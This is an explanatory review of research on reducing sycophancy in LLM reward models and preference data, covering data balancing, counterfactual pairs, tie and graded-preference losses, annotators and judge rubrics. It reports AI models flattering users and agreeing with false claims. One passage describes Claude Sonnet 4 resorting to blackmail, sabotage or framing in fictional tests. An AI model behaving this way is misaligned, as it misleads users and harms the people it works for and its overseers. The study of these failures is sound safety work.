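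*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* balanced its trivia pairs between users who were wrong and users who were right, so the model wouldn't learn to disagree with everyone. After training, sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B.

A model that has become less sycophantic may also accept fewer correct suggestions, so developers have to measure that separately. In one test, described in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), the user suggests the right answer to 1,000 questions that the model first answered wrongly, while admitting to being unsure. With the paper's own training method, Mistral accepted 65% of these corrections and Qwen accepted 80%, more than with the alternative methods. Models trained simply to doubt users can reject true information, according to the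 paper. Balanced training data reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since some of Ma and colleagues' models still traded firmness against openness to evidence after training on such data.

The main difficulty with balancing is that somebody has to know who is right, which is much harder for first chapters than for sums, where it is easy. Developers could make this easier by taking a chapter that experienced editors admire and adding eight pages to its opening in which nothing happens. They would then have a strong chapter and a weak one with a known fault.

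In their audit of preference data, Bhattacharjee and colleagues use separate labels for claims that have no right answer: those that experts dispute, those that rest on faith or values, and personal experiences that nobody else can check. Labeling these "user right" or "user wrong" would add noise. The researchers recommend auditing a dataset by validity, subject and the user's openness to criticism, then reweighting it so that the pressure to agree isn't concentrated where users need correcting.

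The reward model must also be able to tell true from false. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that training against sycophancy worked best when the data excluded claims the model couldn't identify as true or false. If the labels depend on a chapter's quality and the reward model can't judge that quality, it will learn from whatever else predicts the labels.

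Developers who can't rebalance their data might try changing the training prompts. Wichers and colleagues told the model during training that the user's answer was correct, then dropped the instruction at test time. This is meant to make the model tie its agreement to the instruction instead of learning to agree in general. Most such instructions reduced sycophancy, but "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so the method may not carry over to reward models.

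### A tactful truth wherever one exists

If every true reply in a dataset is harsh, annotators who dislike harshness can avoid it only by choosing a false reply. Adding a tactful, truthful reply lets them reject the harsh reply without choosing a false one. It also gives the reward model direct evidence about the kind of reply a good policy should write.

These replies take more work to write and are hard to match with the harsh ones. The gentle reply to the novelist is 40 words long and suggests opening with the quarrel on the stairs, while the harsh one is 17 words long and offers no advice. Annotators might prefer the gentle reply for its advice. If so, the 90% in the table would overstate how much they like a gentle tone. A fairer comparison would use a harsh reply that gives the same advice, such as "No. Nothing happens until page nine, and agents will have binned it by then. Open with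 the quarrel on the stairs, your best scene."

When both replies include the advice, the comparison measures warmth, which is narrower than kindness. Useful advice is also kind, so developers who want to know how much annotators value it should vary the advice in separate pairs.

A tactful reply can also be evasive. A reply that praises the quarrel, mentions that openings are difficult and wishes the novelist luck contains nothing false, but it doesn't answer the question. One way to catch such replies is to ask someone who has read the reply but not the chapter what the novelist should do now. If that person can't tell, the reply doesn't belong in the true, kind group.

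### Making the unwanted feature lose

Developers can also write pairs that penalise a particular fault, a method called counterfactual data augmentation. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj and colleagues used it to correct reward models. For each fault, such as jargon, they took pairs from the models' training data in which neither reply had the fault, and had GPT-4o add it to the losing reply. They then fine-tuned the models on 500 to 1,000 new pairs per fault, in which the original winner beat the altered loser. For jargon and list formatting, they mixed in some ordinary comparisons to keep the data realistic.

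Averaged over five features, the models disagreed with most people on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%. The gap between how often the models and people chose the version with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

The average hides large differences between features:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (points) | 95% confidence interval |
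|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophantic wording | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List formatting | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Vagueness and jargon account for the whole improvement. Disagreement over the other three features rose slightly on average, although the intervals include no change. Disagreement over sycophantic wording rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, which the researchers attribute to overcorrection, because the models had already chosen the agreeable version slightly less often than people did. The tests used only single questions in English, and flattery may matter more in long conversations.

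How the pairs were built helps explain the overcorrection. The reply altered to add flattery was already the worse one, so each new pair sets quality against flattery, much as an honest-or-kind pair sets truth against kindness, and the flattering reply is always labeled worse. Such pairs determine only the difference between the weights on quality and flattery. The reward models could use them because they had already trained on ordinary comparisons, including the original versions of the altered pairs.

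A cleaner pair would contain the same reply with and without the flattery. For the novelist, the preferred reply could be the gentle, accurate one, and the rejected reply a copy that adds "You're the most gifted writer I've come across." This penalises unearned praise without penalising sympathy.

Either way, the developers choose the label in advance. That is reasonable for false praise but risky for warmth, which annotators may rightly value. A label that never varies also sets no limit on the penalty. If 80% of annotators reject a feature, the loss is lowest when the gap in reward is 1.39. If the feature loses every time, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the size of the penalty depends on when training stops. Asking annotators to judge at least some of the rewritten pairs would give the model a measured preference to fit.

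*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) combines rewrites with ties. A language model improves or degrades a reply on one quality at a time, such as factual accuracy, and the reward model is trained to prefer the better version. The reward model is also trained on pairs of existing replies that are attached to an unrelated question and labeled a tie. For example, two replies about a first chapter are equally useless to someone asking how to boil an egg, so the reward model learns not to favor a reply for its length or polish alone. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose by up to 5.4 percentage points, and accuracy on its safety questions rose by up to 13.2.

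The method assumes that only the qualities it varies, and not style, affect a reply's true value. If warmth isn't one of those qualities, the ties could push the reward model's weight on warmth towards zero, even for users who need comfort. Developers can avoid this by including warmth as a quality and measuring how much of it annotators want.

### One writer for both replies

Training can also pass on the habits of whichever models wrote the replies, and matching the replies' visible features may not prevent this.

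Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, trained six models with DPO on pairs about harmful requests. When GPT-4o wrote the winning replies and the model itself wrote the losing ones, a simple classifier could tell winners from losers almost perfectly. The training loss dropped to near zero within the first few steps, which suggests that the models had found a shortcut. They also remained easy to talk into giving harmful answers:

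| Who wrote the replies | Harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o wrote the winners, Llama the losers | 56% |
| Eleven models, with a reward model choosing | 30% |
| Six models, with a reward model choosing | 26% |
| Llama wrote both, with a reward model choosing | 16% |

All six models were safest when they wrote both replies. The comparison with GPT-4o changes both the writer and the labelling method, because nobody checked that GPT-4o's reply was better. The last three rows share a labelling method, so the differences between them are better evidence about the effect of who wrote the replies. In another version, the winning replies came from an existing dataset, and the rate of harmful answers was 51%. Matching the replies' length lowered it only to 49%, and matching their format or relevance didn't lower it at all.

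These results concern safety, and using a single writer may make models less truthful. When Wang and colleagues trained the same six models on general questions, all of them scored 4 to 11 points higher on a test of common misconceptions if GPT-4o had written the winning replies. They consider the differences in general ability minimal, but a stronger writer may supply facts that a small model hasn't learned.

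Blank and colleagues recommend a looser rule of taking the chosen and rejected replies from models that are about equally sycophantic. In practice, they suggest having a judge select replies from a large pool of models. Half of OLMo 3's preference data came from a pool of 23 models, and training on that half alone increased backing down less than half as much as training on the full dataset. The remaining increase may occur because more capable models win more comparisons and also tend to back down more.

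Using one model with two sets of instructions doesn't fully solve the problem. *Icon²* (2025) warns that asking a model to be helpful in one reply and unhelpful in the other, or using different sampling settings, can leave systematic marks on the text. Telling a model to be honest in one reply and kind in the other could do the same.

A safer method is to draw many replies from one model with the same prompt and settings, then sort them. In the earlier example, 30% of the policy's drafts were warm falsehoods, 35% were warm corrections and 35% were harsh corrections. Two drafts picked at random would differ only in truth 21% of the time and only in warmth about 25% of the time. Another 21% of pairs would force a choice between honesty and kindness, and in the remaining third both drafts would be of the same type. These replies also resemble what the policy will write during optimisation. But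 somebody has to sort them, and a policy that seldom makes a particular mistake will produce few examples of it.

### Replies that are hard to write

Changing only the tone of a reply is difficult. A harsh version of "the best scene you have" might easily become "the only scene worth reading", which is a different claim. Reber and colleagues' double rewriting wouldn't cancel that difference.

Language models also follow such instructions loosely. Bhattacharjee and colleagues generated test messages, each meant to pressure the assistant in one particular way, such as flattery or hostility. In a sample of 210, two AI judges that didn't know the intended tactic both identified it as the main one in only 23.3% of messages. Fixed rules are more predictable, but they are limited to simple edits such as removing exclamation marks and can't make a cruel reply gentle. For *DynaCF*, Liu and colleagues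 used simple substitutions and checked that they preserved numbers in maths and code, though they acknowledge that useful content may still change.

Human checking is slower but more reliable. One person could list the claims in the warm version and another those in the harsh version, without seeing each other's work. If the lists differ, the pair doesn't isolate tone.

False, harsh replies pose a different problem, because hardly anyone would tell a novelist, "It's ready. Stop dithering and send it, and stop asking strangers to hold your hand." Annotators may take it for a joke. Leaving such replies out does fairly little harm, since comparisons among the other three kinds of reply determine every score except that of the false, harsh reply, which policies seldom write. A few are still worth including in case the reward model scores them highly and optimisation makes them common. Developers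 could also use curt replies, such as "It's ready" and "It isn't ready", which are cool in tone but natural.

Sometimes there is no kind way to tell the truth. Suppose the novelist sent the manuscript to forty agents yesterday and now asks whether the opening was good enough. If it wasn't, gentle wording helps a little, but the news still hurts and the novelist can't act on it for weeks. An annotator who prefers the lie here is rejecting the truth, not just its tone. Developers should keep such cases, pair the lie with the gentlest truthful reply they can find, and label them as a separate group. Mixing them with cases where tact would have solved the problem would make annotators look more tolerant of lies than they are.

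Other stages of training can also affect sycophancy, however carefully the pairs are chosen. Yang and colleagues found that OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions 82% of the time after preference training, and 94% after a further stage of reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. They recommend addressing sycophancy throughout training, starting with the choice of data for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.

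### A held-out set of test pairs

A few hundred pairs kept out of training can show which rule a reward model has learned. Four kinds of pair are enough to separate the main possibilities:

- **Weak chapter, tone matched:** a warm, true "not yet" against a warm, false "yes".
- **Weak chapter, content matched:** a warm "not yet" against a harsh one.
- **Strong chapter, tone matched:** a warm, true "yes" against a warm, false "not yet".
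- **Self-criticism, tone matched:** the novelist correctly says, "I think my opening drags", and a warm reply that agrees competes with a warm reply that insists the opening is fine.

The table shows how the reply named first would fare under each rule.

| What the model rewards | Weak chapter, tone matched | Weak chapter, content matched | Strong chapter | Self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth and warmth | Wins | Wins | Wins | Wins |
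| Truth only | Wins | Ties | Wins | Wins |
| Falsehood | Loses | Ties | Loses | Loses |
| Agreement | Loses | Ties | Wins | Wins |
| Good news | Loses | Ties | Wins | Loses |
| Warmth only | Ties | Wins | Ties | Ties |
| Harshness | Ties | Loses | Ties | Ties |
| Disagreement | Wins | Ties | Loses | Loses |
| Bad news | Wins | Ties | Loses | Wins |

Every row is different, so if a model consistently followed one of these rules, its choices would show which one. The cases where the user is right are essential. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) includes similar cases when training a sycophancy detector. In 29% of the non-sycophantic examples, the assistant agrees with a user who is right, so a detector that had learned only to spot agreement would misclassify them.

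Most reward models will mix several rules, so developers should look at the size of the score gaps as well as who wins. Write W for the first reply's average lead on weak chapters with matched tone, S for its lead on strong chapters and C for its lead on self-criticism. If the features simply add up, then

weight on truth = (W + S) / 2

weight on agreement = (C − W) / 2

weight on good news = (S − C) / 2

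and the lead on weak chapters with matched content is the weight on warmth. Suppose W is 0.2, S is 2.0 and C is 1.0. The true reply leads on average in all three, yet the model gives 0.4 to agreement and 0.5 to good news, against 1.1 to truth. Its lead of only 0.2 on weak chapters could easily disappear for a more persuasive falsehood.

*JudgeProfile* (2026) similarly estimates how much weight language models acting as judges give to 87 attributes of replies. It found that Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, while the newer Gemma-4-31B gave more to following instructions than to correctness. With so many attributes, the replies have to vary in many separate ways, or the estimated weights will be as ambiguous as those from honest-or-kind pairs.

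With a hundred pairs of each kind, developers could measure a win rate to within about ten percentage points. They should get the replies from writers who didn't contribute to the training data, and include paraphrases of some of them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) trained reward models on stock answers such as "A truthful reply is yes" and then tested them on reworded versions, to see whether the models had learned the meaning or only the phrases. Developers should repeat the four tests on other subjects, because a model that prefers honest replies about first chapters may still prefer reassuring ones about a lump under the skin.

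## What annotators are asked, and who they are

Even a well-chosen pair of replies can get a misleading label. An annotator who dislikes both the harsh truth and the gushing falsehood will still pick one if those are the only options, and the reward model will be trained on that choice as a preference. Developers can keep the same replies but allow a tie or a vote for neither, ask how much better the winner is, ask about truth and kindness separately, or ask for a reason. They can also use different annotators.

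Most of these changes can't make up for a dataset in which every true reply is harsh.

### A tie, or neither

Suppose 60% of annotators would rather choose neither reply to the novelist, while 20% prefer the honest one and 20% the kind one. When forced to choose, five in six of that 60% pick the kind reply, because its friendliness is quick to spot. The kind reply then gets 70% of the votes and a reward 0.85 points higher, although the annotators who had a preference split evenly.

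A tie button avoids this, but the Bradley–Terry model gives ties no probability, so the loss has to change. The statisticians Rao and Kupper proposed an extension in 1967 that subtracts a threshold, t, from each reply's lead. If reply A scores g points more than reply B, then

P(A preferred) = σ(g − t)

P(B preferred) = σ(−g − t)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A preferred) − P(B preferred)

The loss is the negative log probability of the option the annotator chose. A win still pushes the scores apart, and a tie pulls them together. With t = 0 this is the Bradley–Terry model, and with t = 1.10 it predicts that annotators will call two equally good replies a tie half the time. In the example, the best fit gives the two replies equal scores.

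Forcing a choice can also make a real preference look weaker than it is. With a true gap of 2 and t = 1.10, 71% of annotators prefer A, 4% prefer B and 25% see a tie. If the undecided annotators have to choose and toss a coin, the Bradley–Terry model estimates a gap of only 1.61. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) prove in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* that such coin-tossing always shrinks the measured gap. Deleting the ties instead raises the estimate to 2.80 in this example.

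Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, built this model and a similar one by Davidson into DPO and tested them on translation and summarisation. Adding closely matched pairs to ordinary DPO, with one reply still marked as the winner, made the policies worse. The versions with a tie option avoided that decline. But the researchers used automatic scores to pick the ties, so the experiment doesn't show what people mean when they press a tie button.

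People may mean several things by a tie vote. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds that ties in Chatbot Arena are more common between models that voters rate about equally, as tie models assume. But *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) finds that ties are also more likely on very easy or highly objective questions. Two models that both get an easy sum right will tie, even if one is much better overall. The same paper finds that rating systems predict results slightly better when they ignore ties.

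When annotators compare an honest reply with a kind one, a tie shows only that they gave truth and warmth about equal weight. Annotators who value both highly and annotators who value neither would both choose a tie. A separate "neither" option would help, but only if training uses it. *CoArena* (2026), a system for comparing AI agents, records "both unacceptable" as its own label but then counts it as a tie, because the label indicates no preference between the two.

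Developers could keep that information by adding a second term to the loss for each pair that an annotator rejects:

−log σ(−r(A)) − log σ(−r(B))

This pushes both scores below zero. If training also pushes the scores of replies that annotators call acceptable above zero, zero becomes the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable. The reward model is then less likely to treat the winner of a bad pair as a good reply, and developers can discard a batch of drafts that all score below zero instead of sending the novelist the best of them.

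A "neither" button also helps explain why annotators disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous annotators' forced choices are not enough to tell apart random wavering, lasting differences between people and a hidden wish to choose neither. The table shows three extreme cases that all produce a 50–50 split.

| Why the votes split evenly | Same annotator switches when asked again | Annotators choose "neither" if allowed |
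|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between the two | 50% | 0% |
| Half always pick honesty, half always pick kindness | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone dislikes both and picks at random | 50% | 100% |

Asking some annotators the same question twice reveals lasting differences between them, and a "neither" button shows when they reject both replies. Telling the three cases apart requires both measures. Lopsided votes are ambiguous too. If 70% choose the kind reply, as many as 60% of annotators may have wanted neither, even if those annotators split evenly when forced to choose. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data, but following their advice takes little extra work, since a small sample of repeated questions and "neither" votes can supplement a larger set of ordinary choices.

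### How much better the winner is

A graded scale lets annotators record whether the reply they prefer is slightly or much better. Depending on how the loss uses these grades, this could stop a reward model from learning that many people's mild preference for comfort outweighs a few people's strong objection to a dangerous lie.

Suppose seven annotators find the kind reply slightly better and three find the honest reply much better. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three common ways to use such grades. Applied to these ten votes, they give very different results:

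| Use of the grades | Best-fitting gap |
|---|---|
| Ignore them | Kind reply leads by 0.85 |
| Require a lead of 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better" | Kind reply leads by 1.31 |
| Treat "slightly" as a 75% preference and "much" as 95% | Kind reply leads by 0.16 |
| Count "much better" three times | Honest reply leads by 0.25 |

The developers' choice of formula therefore decides which reply wins. Afsharrad and colleagues object that none of these formulas is based on a model of how people assign grades. Their alternative learns from the data how large a gap in scores each grade represents. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that Rao and Kupper's model is the simplest version of the same idea, with one threshold on each side.

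Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from three base models on two datasets with seven-point grades, and tested them on two general benchmarks. The best version of their method had the highest average in seven of the 12 comparisons, so it has an advantage over the simpler formulas, but not a consistent one. It had a clearer advantage over a plain Bradley–Terry model, making 282 errors on one benchmark instead of 433. Its errors were also smaller, averaging 0.50 points instead of 3.83, though part of that difference may come from a penalty in the new method that keeps its scores on a smaller scale.

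*ResponseRank* found less benefit from asking people how strong their preference is. It used MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judge each pair and mark their preference as slight or clear. Training on those marks raised accuracy on a general benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Training on how many of the four annotators agreed raised it by 3.0 points.

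Agreement among annotators is a riskier measure of preference strength when honesty and kindness conflict. If two annotators choose the honest reply and two choose the kind one, all four may feel strongly. A method that treats a split vote as a weak preference would give the least weight to the pairs that people care about most. However developers measure it, strength describes only the gap between the two replies. An annotator who finds the gushing reply "much better" may love comfort or hate rudeness.

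### Truth and kindness on separate scales

Annotators could instead say which reply is truer and, separately, which is kinder. The reward model then needs two outputs, each with its own Bradley–Terry loss, and the developers combine them by a rule they have written down, such as

score = 2 × truth + kindness

If each output is 1 or 0, the gentle truth scores 3, the harsh truth 2, the gushing falsehood 1 and the rude falsehood 0. The developers now decide, instead of annotators, how much a friendly tone can make up for falsehood, and other people can inspect and dispute their rule.

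This works only if the replies are varied enough. In honest-or-kind pairs the truer reply is always the harsher one, so the "truth" output may learn to detect harshness. The gentle truth would then score 0 for truth and 1 for kindness, the same total as the gushing falsehood, while "It's ready. Stop dithering" would score 2. Labeling the output "truth" would make this mistake harder to notice.

The question must make clear whether "kind" covers the novelist's interests or only the reply's tone. It would also help to have different people answer the two questions, since a friendly tone may make a reply seem truer.

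A small pilot suggests that people can judge such questions separately. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three annotators read 48 exchanges and decided whether the user had given a cue, whether the reply had shifted towards it and whether the reply was worse as a result. Any two annotators agreed on 81 to 88% of items, depending on the question, and they agreed most often about whether the reply was worse. But two of the three had co-written the paper, and nobody trained a reward model on the answers.

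MultiPref includes separate judgements of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, but not of kindness. *ResponseRank* didn't train on these judgements separately. Developers can also lose this information before training starts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a simple method that turns ratings into preference data by pairing the highest-rated reply with a random lower-rated one. The reward model then receives a winner and a loser, as it would from a forced choice.

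### Asking for a reason

Annotators who give written reasons can judge truth and tone separately, even when the replies mix the two. An annotator might choose the gushing reply and write, "The other one is right about page nine, but it's cruel." A tie, grade or single choice could not show that this person accepted the criticism but rejected the cruelty.

The ordinary loss has no place for such a sentence, so developers have to add one. They can train the model to predict the reason as well as the choice:

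loss = ordinary loss − w × log P(reason)

where P(reason) is the probability the model gives to the annotator's words and w sets how much they count. Or they can use the reason to make new pairs. The comment about page nine justifies a pair in which a gentle version of the criticism beats the cruel one. This keeps the reward model from mistaking a dislike of cruelty for a taste for falsehood.

Annotators' stated reasons can be unreliable, because people don't always know why they prefer something. Participants in the study of advice about personal conflicts often called the flattering assistants "objective". Lambert notes that written critiques are also harder to collect than choices, and that developers seldom use them extensively. MultiPref also contains written justifications, but *ResponseRank* did not test whether they improve a reward model.

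The evidence that reasons help is better when they appear in the replies a policy learns to imitate. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addressed a problem at Anthropic that has little to do with kindness. In fictional tests, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime to achieve its goals, with an average misconduct rate of 22%.

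The researchers first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests and in which the assistant always behaved well. The rate fell only to 15%. They then produced new examples with added instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its ethical reasons, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant still behaved well in every example, but now it usually explained why, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data of this kind, the rate fell to about 1%.

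A dataset of three million tokens (words or pieces of words) did as well as 85 million tokens of the near-test examples, although it didn't resemble the tests. In it, users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas they face, and the assistant gives thoughtful answers based on Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader set of alignment tests. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude checked each answer against the principles and rewrote it, the misconduct rate was 19%.

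For honest-or-kind data, this suggests including cases other than the usual request for feedback. For example, a user might ask whether to tell a friend that her novel isn't ready, and a good reply would explain how to be truthful without hurting her more than necessary. It also suggests that repeatedly choosing the honest reply may teach less than showing why honesty helps the novelist and how tact fits with it.

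The comparison is limited because the experiments mostly used supervised fine-tuning and did not train reward models or ask people to choose between replies. Given explanations, a reward model might learn a new shortcut, such as favouring any reply that talks about honesty. When Kutasov and colleagues used an existing preference model's scores to select the near-test examples, training worked even less well than when an AI judge checked the assistant's behaviour. They think the preference model was poor at identifying good behaviour in those situations, so a developer shouldn't assume that a model trained on ordinary chats will recognise good conduct in unfamiliar situations.

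### People who judge replies to their own messages

The novelist or a stranger could label the replies. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the people who write the messages also judge the replies.

An annotator may favour agreement without wishing to comfort or flatter, simply by choosing the reply that matches their own belief. Suppose a fifth of people think that muscle can turn into fat. When a user says so, annotators who share the belief choose the agreeing reply 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 20% of the time. Independent annotators would choose it 32% of the time overall, so the reward model would score the correction 0.75 points higher. But a user who holds the belief and labels the replies to their own message would choose the agreeing reply 80% of the time, so it would score 1.39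 points higher than the correction, even though the replies and the public's beliefs are the same.

The paper doesn't test the conjecture, and no test of it appears to have been published. The audit of three preference datasets offers a hint, since Chatbot Arena's voters, who judge replies to their own questions, favoured agreement with mistaken moral claims most strongly. But the datasets differ in so many other ways that the contrast could have another cause.

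A direct test would give the same messages and replies to three groups: the people who wrote the messages, strangers who share their beliefs, and strangers who don't. If belief explains the effect, the first two groups should choose alike. If the writers favour agreement more than like-minded strangers do, they probably also want support.

Even if the conjecture is right, developers shouldn't exclude authors altogether. The novelist knows better than anyone whether a reply was hurtful, and whether the chapter went to forty agents yesterday. An experienced editor can better judge whether the chapter was ready. With separate ratings, developers could ask the novelist whether the reply was kind and the editor whether it was true.

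### Written instructions for AI judges

Annotators usually work from written instructions, which can run to many pages. Lambert notes that outsiders don't normally see these instructions, and that OpenAI's 2022 instructions for InstructGPT, an early assistant, were one of the first exceptions. The instructions matter even more when the annotator is an AI model, because the same wording can shape every label.

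Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta tested how instructions about admirable values affect sycophancy. They started with 3,602 values that earlier research had found in real conversations with AI, and selected 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic replies. These included supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then asked a Claude model to write a scoring guide, or rubric, for each value, without mentioning sycophancy.

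Some of the rubrics rewarded agreement. The supportiveness rubric favoured replies that "validate their views" and marked down replies that "challenge the user's position". The social harmony rubric rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A judge following it would prefer the gushing reply to the gentle, accurate one, although both are friendly.

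The researchers also had a rubric for the opposite of each value. They trained a separate copy of a small Llama model with each of the 40 rubrics, using reinforcement learning in which a judge scored the replies. After 1,000 steps, they measured how often each copy endorsed a claim, or failed to challenge it, when it should have objected.

| Rubric used in training | Average rate of inappropriate agreement |
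|---|---|
| Favours one of the 20 selected values | 39.88% |
| Names no particular value | 37.89% |
| Favours the opposite of a selected value | 36.93% |

The gap between the selected values and their opposites was 2.95 percentage points. It was in the same direction for all 20 values and reached 5.98 points for supportiveness. It grew during training, from 0.34 points after ten steps to 1.66 after 500, so longer training might have widened it further.

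These figures don't measure how much sycophancy ordinary rubrics cause, because the researchers searched for values that would cause it. When they repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, some raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered it. Most of the agreement seen with the selected values also occurred without them, since the rate under the neutral rubric was already 37.89%. The experiment also did not test what a reward model would learn from the judge's preferences, because the judge scored replies directly.

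It does show that a rubric can build agreement into the definition of a good quality. An instruction to "choose the kinder reply" can likewise lead a judge to treat agreement as kindness. Developers could tell the judge to reward replies that deliver their verdict with care, and never to mark a reply down merely for contradicting the user. Before the judge labels anything else, they could test whether it picks the gentle truth or the gushing falsehood.
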